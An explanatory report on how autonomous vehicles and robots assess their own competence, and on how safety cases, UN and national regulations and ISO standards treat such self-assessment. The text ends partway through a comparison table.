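# Self-assessment of competence in safety cases for autonomous robots and vehicles

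## Safety cases, competence and self-assessment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Writing, reviewing and accepting safety cases is a central part of safety work in many industries. Some driverless vehicles and mobile robots complicate this work because they estimate, while operating, whether they can handle their current task. For example, a driverless van might estimate its chance of finishing a route when fog comes down, and stop or ask for help if that chance is low. Whoever writes or reviews the safety case then has to decide whether the self-assessment counts as a safety measure, as evidence for a claim, or as neither.

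### The structure of a safety case

Suppose a company wants a small driverless van to carry parcels around a university campus at no more than 20 km/h. The top claim of its safety case is that the van is acceptably safe for this job on this campus. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the company splits it into claims that can be tested. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a pattern for the first split, with one claim that the system is sufficiently safe inside the conditions its designers defined and another that it remains so when it ends up outside them. For the van, the first claim might cover the mapped campus roads in daylight, in dry weather or light rain. The second would cover a storm that starts halfway through a delivery round.

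The splitting continues until each claim is narrow enough to check against evidence. One claim might be that the van stops short of a pedestrian who steps out eight metres ahead. The evidence could be track tests of the brakes at full load and test results for the pedestrian-detection software. Some statements are deliberately left unsupported, as assumptions. The author may assume that no other vehicle on the campus drives faster than 30 km/h. If lorries regularly do 50, any claim that depends on that assumption is no longer supported. Six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed safety cases with roboticists at a workshop in Manchester in 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that one expectation from the workshop was that a case should explicitly state its assumptions about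 the system's capabilities and its environment.

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements.

| Element | Symbol | In the van's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The van stops short of a pedestrian who steps out eight metres ahead |
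| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | Argument over operation inside and outside the defined conditions |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Report of the braking tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Map of the campus roads |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | No other vehicle on the campus exceeds 30 km/h |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Full load gives the longest stopping distance |

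Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads connect a claim or a strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author has left undeveloped. The standard also forbids a claim from supporting itself, directly or through other claims.

The diagram shows the author's assertion that these sub-claims are enough to establish this claim, but it does not prove that they are. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest inference, for example by asking whether eight metres is enough when a child runs out from behind a parked car.

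### Operating limits and fallback

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, including the roads, weather, speeds and surroundings. ASAM, a standards organisation for the vehicle industry, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD may be an urban area with predefined routes that pedestrians and cyclists also use, and a motorway system, whose ODD may be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only.

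The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis within a specific ODD. The driving task covers steering, braking, watching the surroundings and choosing manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or scheduling trips. Strictly speaking, then, deciding whether the campus van should set out at all is not part of the driving task.

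Sometimes the system can no longer continue as planned, for example because a part breaks or the weather moves outside the ODD. Its response is called the fallback, and the state that the fallback should reach is the minimal risk condition, which the Commission defines as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The word "minimal" suggests the lowest possible risk, but the definition requires only a reduction. The first version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, required the likelihood of a collision to be at its minimum. The second version, published five months later, requires only a stopped condition that reduces the risk. Drafters of the United Nations rules on automated driving now write "mitigated risk condition", and a UK paper of September 2026 still lists the definition as an open question, according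 to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these rules.

Most people would accept a stop on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on as a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asked whether a vehicle stopped in an active travel lane has reached one. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, includes a stop in lane among the possible end states, along with the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. Where the vehicle stops may matter little for a van at walking pace on a quiet campus road. Just past a blind bend on a faster road, the stopped vehicle is itself a hazard, and a safety case that ends with the vehicle stopping leaves out that risk.

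### What competence means

Competence is the ability to carry out a given task to a stated standard under given conditions. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, take the definition apart. They start from an agent, by which they mean the algorithms, models and data, without the physical machine. The agent works in a context, which takes in the hardware, the roads, the temperature and anything else that affects the task, whether or not the designers thought of it. Agent and context together produce outcomes, such as delivery time or damaged goods, and an evaluator compares those outcomes with a standard. For a task with a plain pass or fail, competence comes down to a probability:

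P(outcome *O* meets standard *Σ* | agent *A*, context *C*)

Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Software that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread as well, since the cargo hardly changes the task. But if the owner decides after the design is finished that the truck should also save fuel or strictly obey every speed limit, the earlier assessment of its competence no longer holds. They also contrast a loose statement of competence with a precise one. The loose statement is that the truck copes with city streets and heavy loads in hot, humid weather. The precise one is that it can avoid the gang over 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors work at between 0 and 30 °C. The precise statement is much more useful in a safety case because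 a test can show it to be false.

Average performance hides this detail. Suppose the campus van completes 99 per cent of its trips in dry weather and 80 per cent in heavy rain, and that it rains heavily on one trip in twenty. Its overall success rate is then 98 per cent, which does not help anyone decide whether to send the van out in heavy rain. The ODD does not settle this either, because designers set its boundary in advance. The van may be unable to handle an awkward junction well inside that boundary, or may manage well a little way outside it.

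People also confuse competence with the confidence score of a classifier, the part of the software that labels what the sensors pick up. A score of 0.97 for "pedestrian" applies to one label for one object. It doesn't measure whether the van can brake in time, and an object that the detector misses gets no score. The van can also handle some situations in which the classifier is uncertain. For example, the classifier may give "pedestrian" and "cyclist" similar scores, but this causes no difficulty because the van stops for both.

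Fault monitoring covers only part of what a competence estimate has to cover. The European Commission's regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. It distinguishes hazards caused by malfunction from hazards "without system faults", which include missed detections, fog, shadows and low sun. A camera in thick fog passes every self-test but shows nothing useful. Conversely, the van may lose a rear camera and still be able to drive forwards to the depot. A safety case that treats fault status and competence as equivalent does not cover situations where fault-free equipment meets conditions it cannot handle.

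### Assessment from outside and by the machine itself

The evaluator in this scheme can be a user, a designer, a separate monitoring module or the agent itself. Outside assessment is more familiar, and includes track tests, simulations, audits and trial periods with a safety driver. Abeywickrama and colleagues list proof of an autonomous system's behavioural competency among the evidence a safety case needs, and a company would normally supply that proof through tests of this kind. Outside assessors can see what really happened, but their verdict was reached earlier and covers a type of vehicle over a range of conditions. Self-assessment is attractive because it judges a particular vehicle on its current run, in the current weather, which earlier testing cannot do.

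Self-assessment can happen before, during or after a task. In the doughnut example, a dispatcher might want an estimate before the truck leaves, to decide whether to send it or wait. During the run, news of a closed road may require a new estimate. Afterwards, an assessment helps to decide whether the software or hardware needs an upgrade. Before the task, the agent has only its own simulations and any records of earlier runs. On a first trip through a new road network there are no such records, so the estimate is weakest where the operator most wants it. During and after the task, the software can compare what happened with what its model predicted, and a large gap is a warning. One good result doesn't prove much, since the truck may get through because the gang's motorcycles broke down.

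### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of error

Luck of that sort points to a distinction that runs through the whole field. Some uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. Even with a perfect model of the gang's habits, nobody could predict every turn it takes, and the truck would sometimes run into it. Other uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge in the model. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices push the gang into new tactics, so that it gives up the chase early or lies in wait at places that are hard to escape from, while the truck's model still contains the old behaviour. Specialists call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. (Israelsen and colleagues propose a framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, with five indicators; one rates the outcomes that the agent's model predicts, and another rates how well that model matches the real world.)

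Randomness and lack of knowledge need different remedies. If the van's estimate of its competence is low because the square is full of students who wander in all directions, waiting for a quieter hour will raise it. If the estimate is low because the van has never driven in snow, waiting won't help, and someone has to gather data or keep the van indoors. The distinction also matters for a safety case, because "one failure in a thousand runs" can be a fair statement of the risk where randomness dominates, but the figure is in doubt where the model lacks knowledge.

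To act on an estimate, a machine needs a threshold. A runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation, raises an alarm when the estimated chance of success falls below that threshold. A missed failure is a dangerous failure that the monitor flags too late or not at all. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have gone well. Suppose 20 of the van's next 1,000 runs would end in a dangerous failure. The monitor flags 18 of them early enough to act on, a detection rate of 90 per cent. It also raises an alarm on 49 of the 980 good runs, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Nearly three in four of the 67 alarms are therefore false, because good runs are so much more common than bad ones. A higher threshold would catch more of the failures but also stop more of the good runs.

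Where to set the alarm threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In one experiment that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 255 people played the dispatcher. The penalty was heavy for approving a run that ended in capture and light for cancelling a run. That ordering is surely right for most vehicles, but false alarms can also do harm. Each one triggers a fallback, and if the fallback is to stop in a live lane, it creates a risk on a run that would otherwise have been safe.

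One cause of missed failures is peculiar to self-assessment, which may rely on the same faulty model as the planner. If the campus van's model gives wet cobbles the same grip as wet asphalt, the planner will pick a speed that is safe only on the asphalt. The self-assessment then simulates the approach to a crossing a thousand times with the same grip value, and the van stops in time in every simulation. The estimated probability of stopping is close to 1, but on the real cobbles the van slides into the crossing. Running ten thousand simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the grip value.

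For this reason, Israelsen and colleagues distinguish between an agent's perceived competency and its actual competency. They see some protection in using an external standard, which the agent cannot change, and in checking one indicator against another. But they concede that the data behind the estimate still come largely from "the agent's own rendition of the task". GSN's rule against loops does not prevent this problem, because two claims can rely on the same error without forming a loop in the diagram. For example, the claim that the van plans safe speeds and the claim that it recognises when it cannot cope can both depend on the same wrong figure for the grip of wet cobbles.

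## What laws and standards require of vehicles and robots

Nearly all the main rules and standards for driverless vehicles require a safety case or a similar argument. Most also require the vehicle to detect when it has a fault or has left its operational design domain. None of them names the machine's own estimate of its competence as evidence of safety. The main robot standards do not require a safety case. A safety case author who wants to rely on self-assessment therefore has to show how it meets requirements that are mostly about faults, boundaries and stopping distances.

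Laws bind manufacturers directly. Consensus standards, which committees of engineers write, are binding only where a law, contract or insurer requires them, but courts and regulators often use them as a measure of good practice.

### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, approved two regulations on automated driving systems with almost the same technical content. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty, and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) under a 1958 treaty. Under the 1958 Agreement, when one country's authority approves a type of vehicle, the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The 1998 Agreement has no such mutual recognition. Each party should start a process to bring all or part of a GTR into its own law, and must explain in writing if it cannot, according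 to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency. The United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 Agreement. All three voted for GTR 26, along with the EU, Japan, the UK and six others, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026).

R185 and GTR 26 also take effect at different times. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft of R185 on 30 July 2026. R185 will be adopted and enter into force only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new framework was expected to apply about a month after the vote, which was too early for R185. GTR 26 has been in the 1998 Agreement's registry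 since the day of the vote, but it applies to manufacturers only through national law.

Both texts require a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it alongside a safety management system (the company's own processes for finding and controlling hazards), tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, at first limited R157, an older regulation on automated lane keeping, to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A regulator can write a fixed set of tests for such narrow conditions. The 2026 rules have to cover shuttles, taxis and lorries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that Japan's delegate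 told WP.29 these rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the rules also set no single performance figure. The general requirement is that the system perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

Several paragraphs of R185 and GTR 26 bear directly on self-assessment. The first number of each paragraph is two higher in R185, so 7.3.1.3 in R185 corresponds to 5.3.1.3 in GTR 26. Paragraph 7.3.1.3 concerns the ODD in the safety case. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that ODD attributes and their values can depend on each other. For the campus van, the heaviest rain it can work in may depend on its speed, and a safety case that lists the two limits separately would miss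 this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) reports that paragraph 5.3.1.16 of the GTR requires a description of how the system responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy, a mix of different systems or the removal of some driving functions. The same amendments added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The campus van's maker would have to disclose that its simulator's grip values hold for asphalt and that nobody has checked them on wet cobbles. If the self-assessment uses the same simulator, an assessor would then know where to look for a shared error.

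The vehicle must respond when it leaves its ODD, so something must detect the exit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a UK discussion paper of September 2026 lists five reasons for a fallback to a mitigated risk condition: collisions, faults, termination by a remote operator, ODD exits, and a human user's failure to take over. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites clause 3.12 of SAE J3016, the engineering vocabulary from which most of these rules take their terms. That clause gives only two reasons for fallback, a system failure that affects performance and an exit from the ODD. J3016 also allows brief operation outside the ODD when conditions change suddenly, for example when lane markings become obscured.

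A low competence estimate may fit none of these categories. For example, the van might reach an awkward junction on a dry afternoon, well inside its ODD and with every component working, and estimate a 70 per cent chance of getting through without trouble. The manufacturer can still program the van to stop in such a case, but this goes beyond the triggers in J3016, and the manufacturer would itself have to justify the response.

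One way to address this is to write the estimate into the ODD, so that "estimated chance of success above 95 per cent" becomes an operating condition like "rain below 4 mm an hour". The van at the junction would then have left its ODD, and the usual duties would apply. But an assessor would have to test the van's estimator before they could locate this boundary, whereas checking a rain limit takes only a rain gauge. The claim that the van is safe inside its ODD also becomes nearly circular, because the van's own estimate of safety now defines the ODD.

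R185 is fairly detailed about how the system judges people. Some features rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, and paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1 concerns whether this person is looking at the area relevant to the driving task. A proposal for the guidance lists the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instrument display as possible areas. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries contain nothing comparable on how a system should judge its own chance of success.

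### Evidence and reporting under the UN rules

The evidence for a UN safety case comes mainly from outside the driving system. Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests and may choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it, according to a European Commission proposal on paragraph 8.3.3.1 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Tests at the boundary and beyond matter most for a self-assessment because they show whether the vehicle can detect situations it can't handle.

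A related proposal, on paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, deals with coverage, the extent to which the tests sample what the vehicle will encounter. An assessor can look at the operating environment, behavioural competencies, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but according to a footnote, none of these can document coverage on its own. For tests of the fallback response, under paragraph 7.3.2.14, the drafters removed earlier references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. Manufacturers should instead explain why they chose the scenarios and the number of tests. This lets them fit the tests to the vehicle, but one manufacturer could run 20 tests and another 2,000 to support the same claim.

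The rules neither name nor exclude a machine's own estimate of its competence as evidence, and under a safety-case approach a manufacturer may submit any evidence it can defend. However, the assessor may have little guidance for judging it. Another UK paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of R185 have no matching assessment provision in section 8, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

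After deployment, manufacturers must report certain events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary (Annex 3, item 2). This requirement is only a limited check on self-assessment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, the engineering society behind J3016. SAE argues that the item does not cover conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop, or stops in unsafe places, since the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. On that reading, if a van correctly judges that it cannot go on and then parks just past a blind bend, the stop is not reportable under this item. A safety case that relies on stopping therefore needs its own records of where the vehicle stops. One way to keep them is through safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to claims in the case.

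WP.29 extended the drafting group's mandate for three years to continue work on the texts, and remote assistance is on the list of subjects that the original versions left out. Japan has also raised end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Governments and companies that responded to Japan's enquiries generally thought that R185 could apply to such systems without special treatment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The estimator is harder to check in these systems. In a conventional design, an engineer can compare the position used by the planner with the one used by the self-assessment, but this comparison may not be possible if one learned model produces both the steering and the confidence in it.

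### EU and national rules

EU law on fully automated vehicles predates the UN texts. Annex II of the Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires the system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), to respond when a condition no longer holds, and to anticipate when the vehicle will leave the ODD. German and Swiss rules use different names for the driving system, but *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how vehicles resume driving after a fallback, treats the ability to drive lawfully, handle foreseeable traffic, and recognise ODD limits and technical malfunctions as common to the definition. The EU regulation also requires a documented safety concept and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, which together serve much of the purpose of a safety case. The Commission amended the regulation in 2026 and restated, among other things,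 what counts as automated valet parking.

What such a rule means in practice is clearer from a worked argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets one out for driverless trucks that run between freight hubs. Its top claim, G1, is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support it:

- G1.1: the truck correctly classifies the current value of each ODD attribute, such as the weather.
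- G1.2: it compares those values with the permitted ones and recognises an exit.
- G1.3: a recognised exit leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

G1.2 is little more than a table lookup, and engineers can test G1.3 on a track. Most of the difficulty is in G1.1, because a monitor that checks ODD limits depends on perceiving the conditions correctly. If the truck classifies heavy rain as light rain, it can drive on into a storm even though the comparison and the manoeuvre software both work perfectly.

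French law comes closest to an explicit duty of self-assessment. DGITM (2022), the transport directorate of the French government, quotes article L319-3 of the traffic code, which requires the system to request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold, when it anticipates that they will probably no longer hold during the manoeuvre, or when its "operating state no longer allows it to exercise dynamic control of the vehicle". This last condition is broader than a fault or an ODD exit, and might cover a system that is working normally but cannot handle a junction. The word "probably" in the second condition implies a forecast, but the passage gives neither a probability threshold nor a test of the forecast's accuracy.

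UNECE's R171 covers driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. It accepts that such a system may fail to recognise some of its own limits, because the driver is there to notice them. Where the law lets the driver look away, the system must recognise those limits itself.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise vehicles that can travel "safely" and "legally" without a person monitoring them. Ministers judge this against a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation also covers particular locations and circumstances, much as an ODD does. The Act does not mention safety cases, although the Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to it, had recommended that developers submit one. Secondary legislation will set the detail, and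 in June 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027. The Act provides for a "transition demand" where a feature can hand control back to a person, and the vehicle has to deal safely with a person who does not respond. The Act leaves it to the authorisation requirements and the manufacturer to settle how the vehicle knows when to issue the demand.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system performs its own fallback. The standard is unusually specific about the fallback. A Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes, should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and may stop in its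 lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the system cannot be reactivated until someone restarts the vehicle's powertrain. These rules address the blind-bend problem more directly than a definition that accepts any stable stop. The Chinese delegate at WP.29 said the national regulation was based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, so it is likely to include a safety case.

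The US federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal rule requires them to write a safety case for an automated driving system. NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the planned chapters include one on safety cases, one on system capabilities and "behavioral competencies", and one on verification and validation with advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and the agency intends to release draft chapters one at a time.

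A behavioural competency is something a vehicle should be able to do in traffic, such as merge at high speed or get through a work zone. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles took a list of 28 from researchers at California PATH, a transport institute at the University of California, Berkeley. Engineers test these competencies by observing the vehicle from outside, for example as it drives through a work zone they have set up. A pass shows that this version of the software managed this kind of work zone on the day of the test, but not whether the vehicle would have recognised one it could not manage. A test programme could measure that by recording the vehicle's own estimate of whether it will succeed before each attempt and comparing it with the result, but a list of competencies alone does not require this.

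### Consensus standards for automated vehicles

UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition dates from March 2023, deals most directly with safety cases. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and lists in detail the topics the case must cover, with rules on which topics can be skipped and for what reasons. It does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. Clause 8 covers autonomy functions, including the ODD, perception and machine learning, and the case must address how the system detects departures from the ODD and what risk remains while it responds. Clause 16 requires safety performance indicators, and clause 17 requires an independent assessment. A manufacturer can use a competence estimate in its argument if it also argues why the estimate should be believed and what happens when it is wrong.

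ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The older ISO 26262 covers faults and ranks safety goals from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. A working camera that cannot see in thick fog falls under ISO 21448. The standard directs engineers to find the conditions that trigger such weaknesses and then to reduce the risk (clause 8), for example with better sensors, tighter operating limits or a handover to a driver. They test known scenarios (clause 10), search for unknown ones (clause 11) and keep watching after release (clause 13). Clause 12 requires them to evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which amounts to a safety argument even though the standard does not prescribe a full safety case. A runtime monitor can be one of the risk-reduction measures, but it has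 weaknesses of its own, so engineers must also search for the conditions that trigger those. For example, the fog that blinds the camera may also prevent the monitor from detecting the problem.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues ahead of a full standard. Clause 8 calls for an assurance argument for the AI system, and clause 14 covers measures during operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies the specification to a component that detects whether a vehicle is on a motorway, and so inside its ODD, or on a road that merely looks like one. The paper turns concerns about this detector into testable requirements. The detector may make no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation,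 and the vehicle must start a fallback if the detector's uncertainty passes a set threshold. A further check compares the vehicle's estimated positions with a detailed map over a long period to catch slow errors that each self-check would miss, such as a sensor gradually shifting out of alignment.

In this example, the detector's uncertainty triggers an action, and the detector has its own error limit. The paper does not use the detector's confidence as proof that the vehicle is safe. One false classification in ten hours is tolerable if the detector mistakes a motorway for an ordinary road and the vehicle hands over or pulls off needlessly. The opposite error could leave an automated system driving among pedestrians and oncoming traffic. The single limit does not distinguish between these errors, although the paper's hazard analysis identifies a missed exit as the dangerous one.

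BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is the British edition of ISO/TS 5083, which covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety, from design through testing to operation after deployment. It excludes systems that were already in operation or development when it was published. Many of its ideas come from *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by eleven companies, which informed ISO/TR 4804, the predecessor of ISO/TS 5083. The white paper lists reacting to "insufficient nominal performance" as a capability that automated vehicles need, along with reacting to failures. This is close to a duty to notice and act on low competence, but the guidance is voluntary.

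### Robots and machinery

Robot safety standards come from a different tradition, in which the manufacturer assesses the risks, designs out what it can, adds protective functions for the rest and writes instructions for the user. If the parcel company installed a robot arm at its depot to load the campus van, part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 would apply to the robot and part 2 to the application around it. Neither part requires a safety case or contains a direct equivalent of an ODD. The closest concepts are the intended use and the safeguarded space.

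The arm does have to monitor certain limits, such as its speed, its position and the distance to people. ISO 10218-2 includes a method called speed and separation monitoring. The arm must stop before a person can reach it, so the system keeps a minimum distance, for which ISO/TS 15066 set out a formula in 2016:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot arm reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before it is detected. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot arm takes half a second to react and stop, S_h is 0.8 m. With 0.05 m for S_r, 0.10 m for S_s, 0.20 m for C, 0.10 m for Z_d and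 0.01 m for Z_r, the minimum distance is 1.26 m.

The formula includes uncertainty as a fixed allowance that the manufacturer establishes in advance. A designer might replace it with a live estimate from a learned vision system, so that the arm can work closer to people when the picture is clear. If the vision system reports an uncertainty of 0.02 m when its real error is 0.10 m, the arm allows a gap of 1.18 m, which is 8 cm too small. This risk would not arise if the live estimate could only lengthen the gap set by the fixed allowance.

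ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that help people in daily life, such as mobile servants and machines that carry or physically support a person. Clause 5.12 deals with hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and requires a design in which wrong decisions do not create unacceptable risk. A manufacturer can make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm that a wrong one can do. If a robot hands drinks to a frail person, for example, more training data might help it tell a hot cup from a cold one, and a lid on every cup would limit the harm from a mistake. The clause allows the robot to assess its own competence, but sets no standard for how good that assessment must be.

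The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It doesn't apply to road vehicles that come under EU type approval, but it covers the depot arm and many mobile robots. Part A of its Annex I lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers must involve an independent conformity assessment body in certifying these products. Under Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, such machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and be correctable at all times.

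The Machinery Regulation's term "self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the depot. It is less clear whether "partially self-evolving" covers the many estimators that learn only at the factory and stay fixed until an engineer installs a new version. Carmakers already use this factory-trained approach. An informal UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes regulated safety systems as ones that do not learn in the field, where each retraining produces a new version that must be validated and assessed again. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a dispute over the regulation could treat a fixed network as covered.

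For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also provides for a supervisory function (section 3.2.4 of Annex III). The supervisor must receive alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations, "present or impending", that require intervention. To warn of an impending situation, a mobile robot needs some way to predict it, and a competence estimate could supply the prediction. The technical file must also describe the capabilities and limitations of sensor-fed and autonomous systems where safety depends on sensor data. An account of when the self-assessment fails would belong there, but the regulation does not require the manufacturer to connect it to a structured safety argument.

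### Performance levels and statistical estimators

The robot standards rely on ISO 13849-1, revised in 2023, which grades the safety functions of a machine's control system, such as stopping the arm when somebody opens the gate. The designer chooses a required level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. The function must then reach that level, which corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

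| Performance level | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |

Level d is common for functions that protect people from industrial robots. It allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The designer works out the level from the structure of the circuit (for example, whether there are two independent channels), the expected lifetime of the components, the share of dangerous faults that built-in tests detect, and precautions against a single cause disabling both channels. This method suits relays, switches and processors. A relay, for example, wears out with use, its manufacturer has data on thousands like it, and a second relay will probably not fail at the same time. For software, the standard relies on a disciplined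 development process in which engineers specify what the software must do, write it, and test it against the specification.

Suppose the depot arm instead depends on a camera and a learned network that recognises people. The network doesn't wear out, but it can miss a person because of what is in the picture, perhaps a courier in a grey coat crouching behind grey boxes, and it will miss the same picture every time. How often it fails therefore depends on how often couriers crouch behind boxes at that depot, which isn't in any component's data sheet. The engineers trained a network because nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that contains a person, so there is also no complete specification to test it against.

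The units don't match either. Tests of a vision network usually report errors per image, while level d allows less than 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a network that misses people in one image out of 10,000 would make about 11 misses an hour if somebody was always in view. A single missed image rarely matters, because the next one arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But misses are not independent, and the courier behind the boxes may stay invisible for 20 seconds, or 600 images in a row. Converting errors per image into dangerous failures per hour requires knowing how misses cluster and how often people get into the positions that cause them, and ISO 13849-1 has no method for this.

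A manufacturer could try to measure the rate of dangerous failures directly. If a test produces none, a rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below three divided by the hours tested. Showing a rate below one per million hours therefore takes three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is more than 340 years for one arm. A thousand arms could do it in about four months of continuous work, provided that the test depots resemble those where the arm will be sold and that nobody changes the network in the meantime.

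Adding a second channel helps less with neural networks than with relays, because two networks trained on the same pictures tend to miss the same things, such as a grey coat. Physically separating the computers does not prevent this. The second channel could use a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, which measures distance rather than colour. The scanner may then be able to perform the safety function alone.

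ISO 13849-1 uses the term diagnostic coverage for the share of dangerous faults that built-in tests detect, and its "medium" band starts at 90 per cent. These are faults in the control system, such as a stuck relay or a damaged memory cell, and the coverage stays much the same wherever the machine works. A competence monitor's detection rate comes from a particular sample of runs and may be quite different in a darker depot, so entering a rate of 90 per cent into the formula as diagnostic coverage would give a performance level with no real meaning.

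The estimator can still be useful. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that takes part in a safety function from AI that only influences safety indirectly, and notes that existing functional safety standards cannot be applied to every kind of AI technology. In the depot, a laser scanner rated at performance level d could stop the arm whenever somebody comes too close, while the learned estimator slows the arm earlier if it predicts a problem. The estimator then needs no performance level, as long as it cannot override the scanner. It also does not count as risk reduction under ISO 13849-1, even if it prevents most of the close calls.

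### The texts compared

The table gives the position as of December 2026. "Silent" means that the text neither accepts nor rules out the machine's own estimate.

| Text | Is a safety case required? | Must the machine detect its own limits? | Is its own estimate accepted as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN GTR 26 and R185 | Yes | Yes, for faults and ODD exit | Silent; tests and audits are the main evidence |
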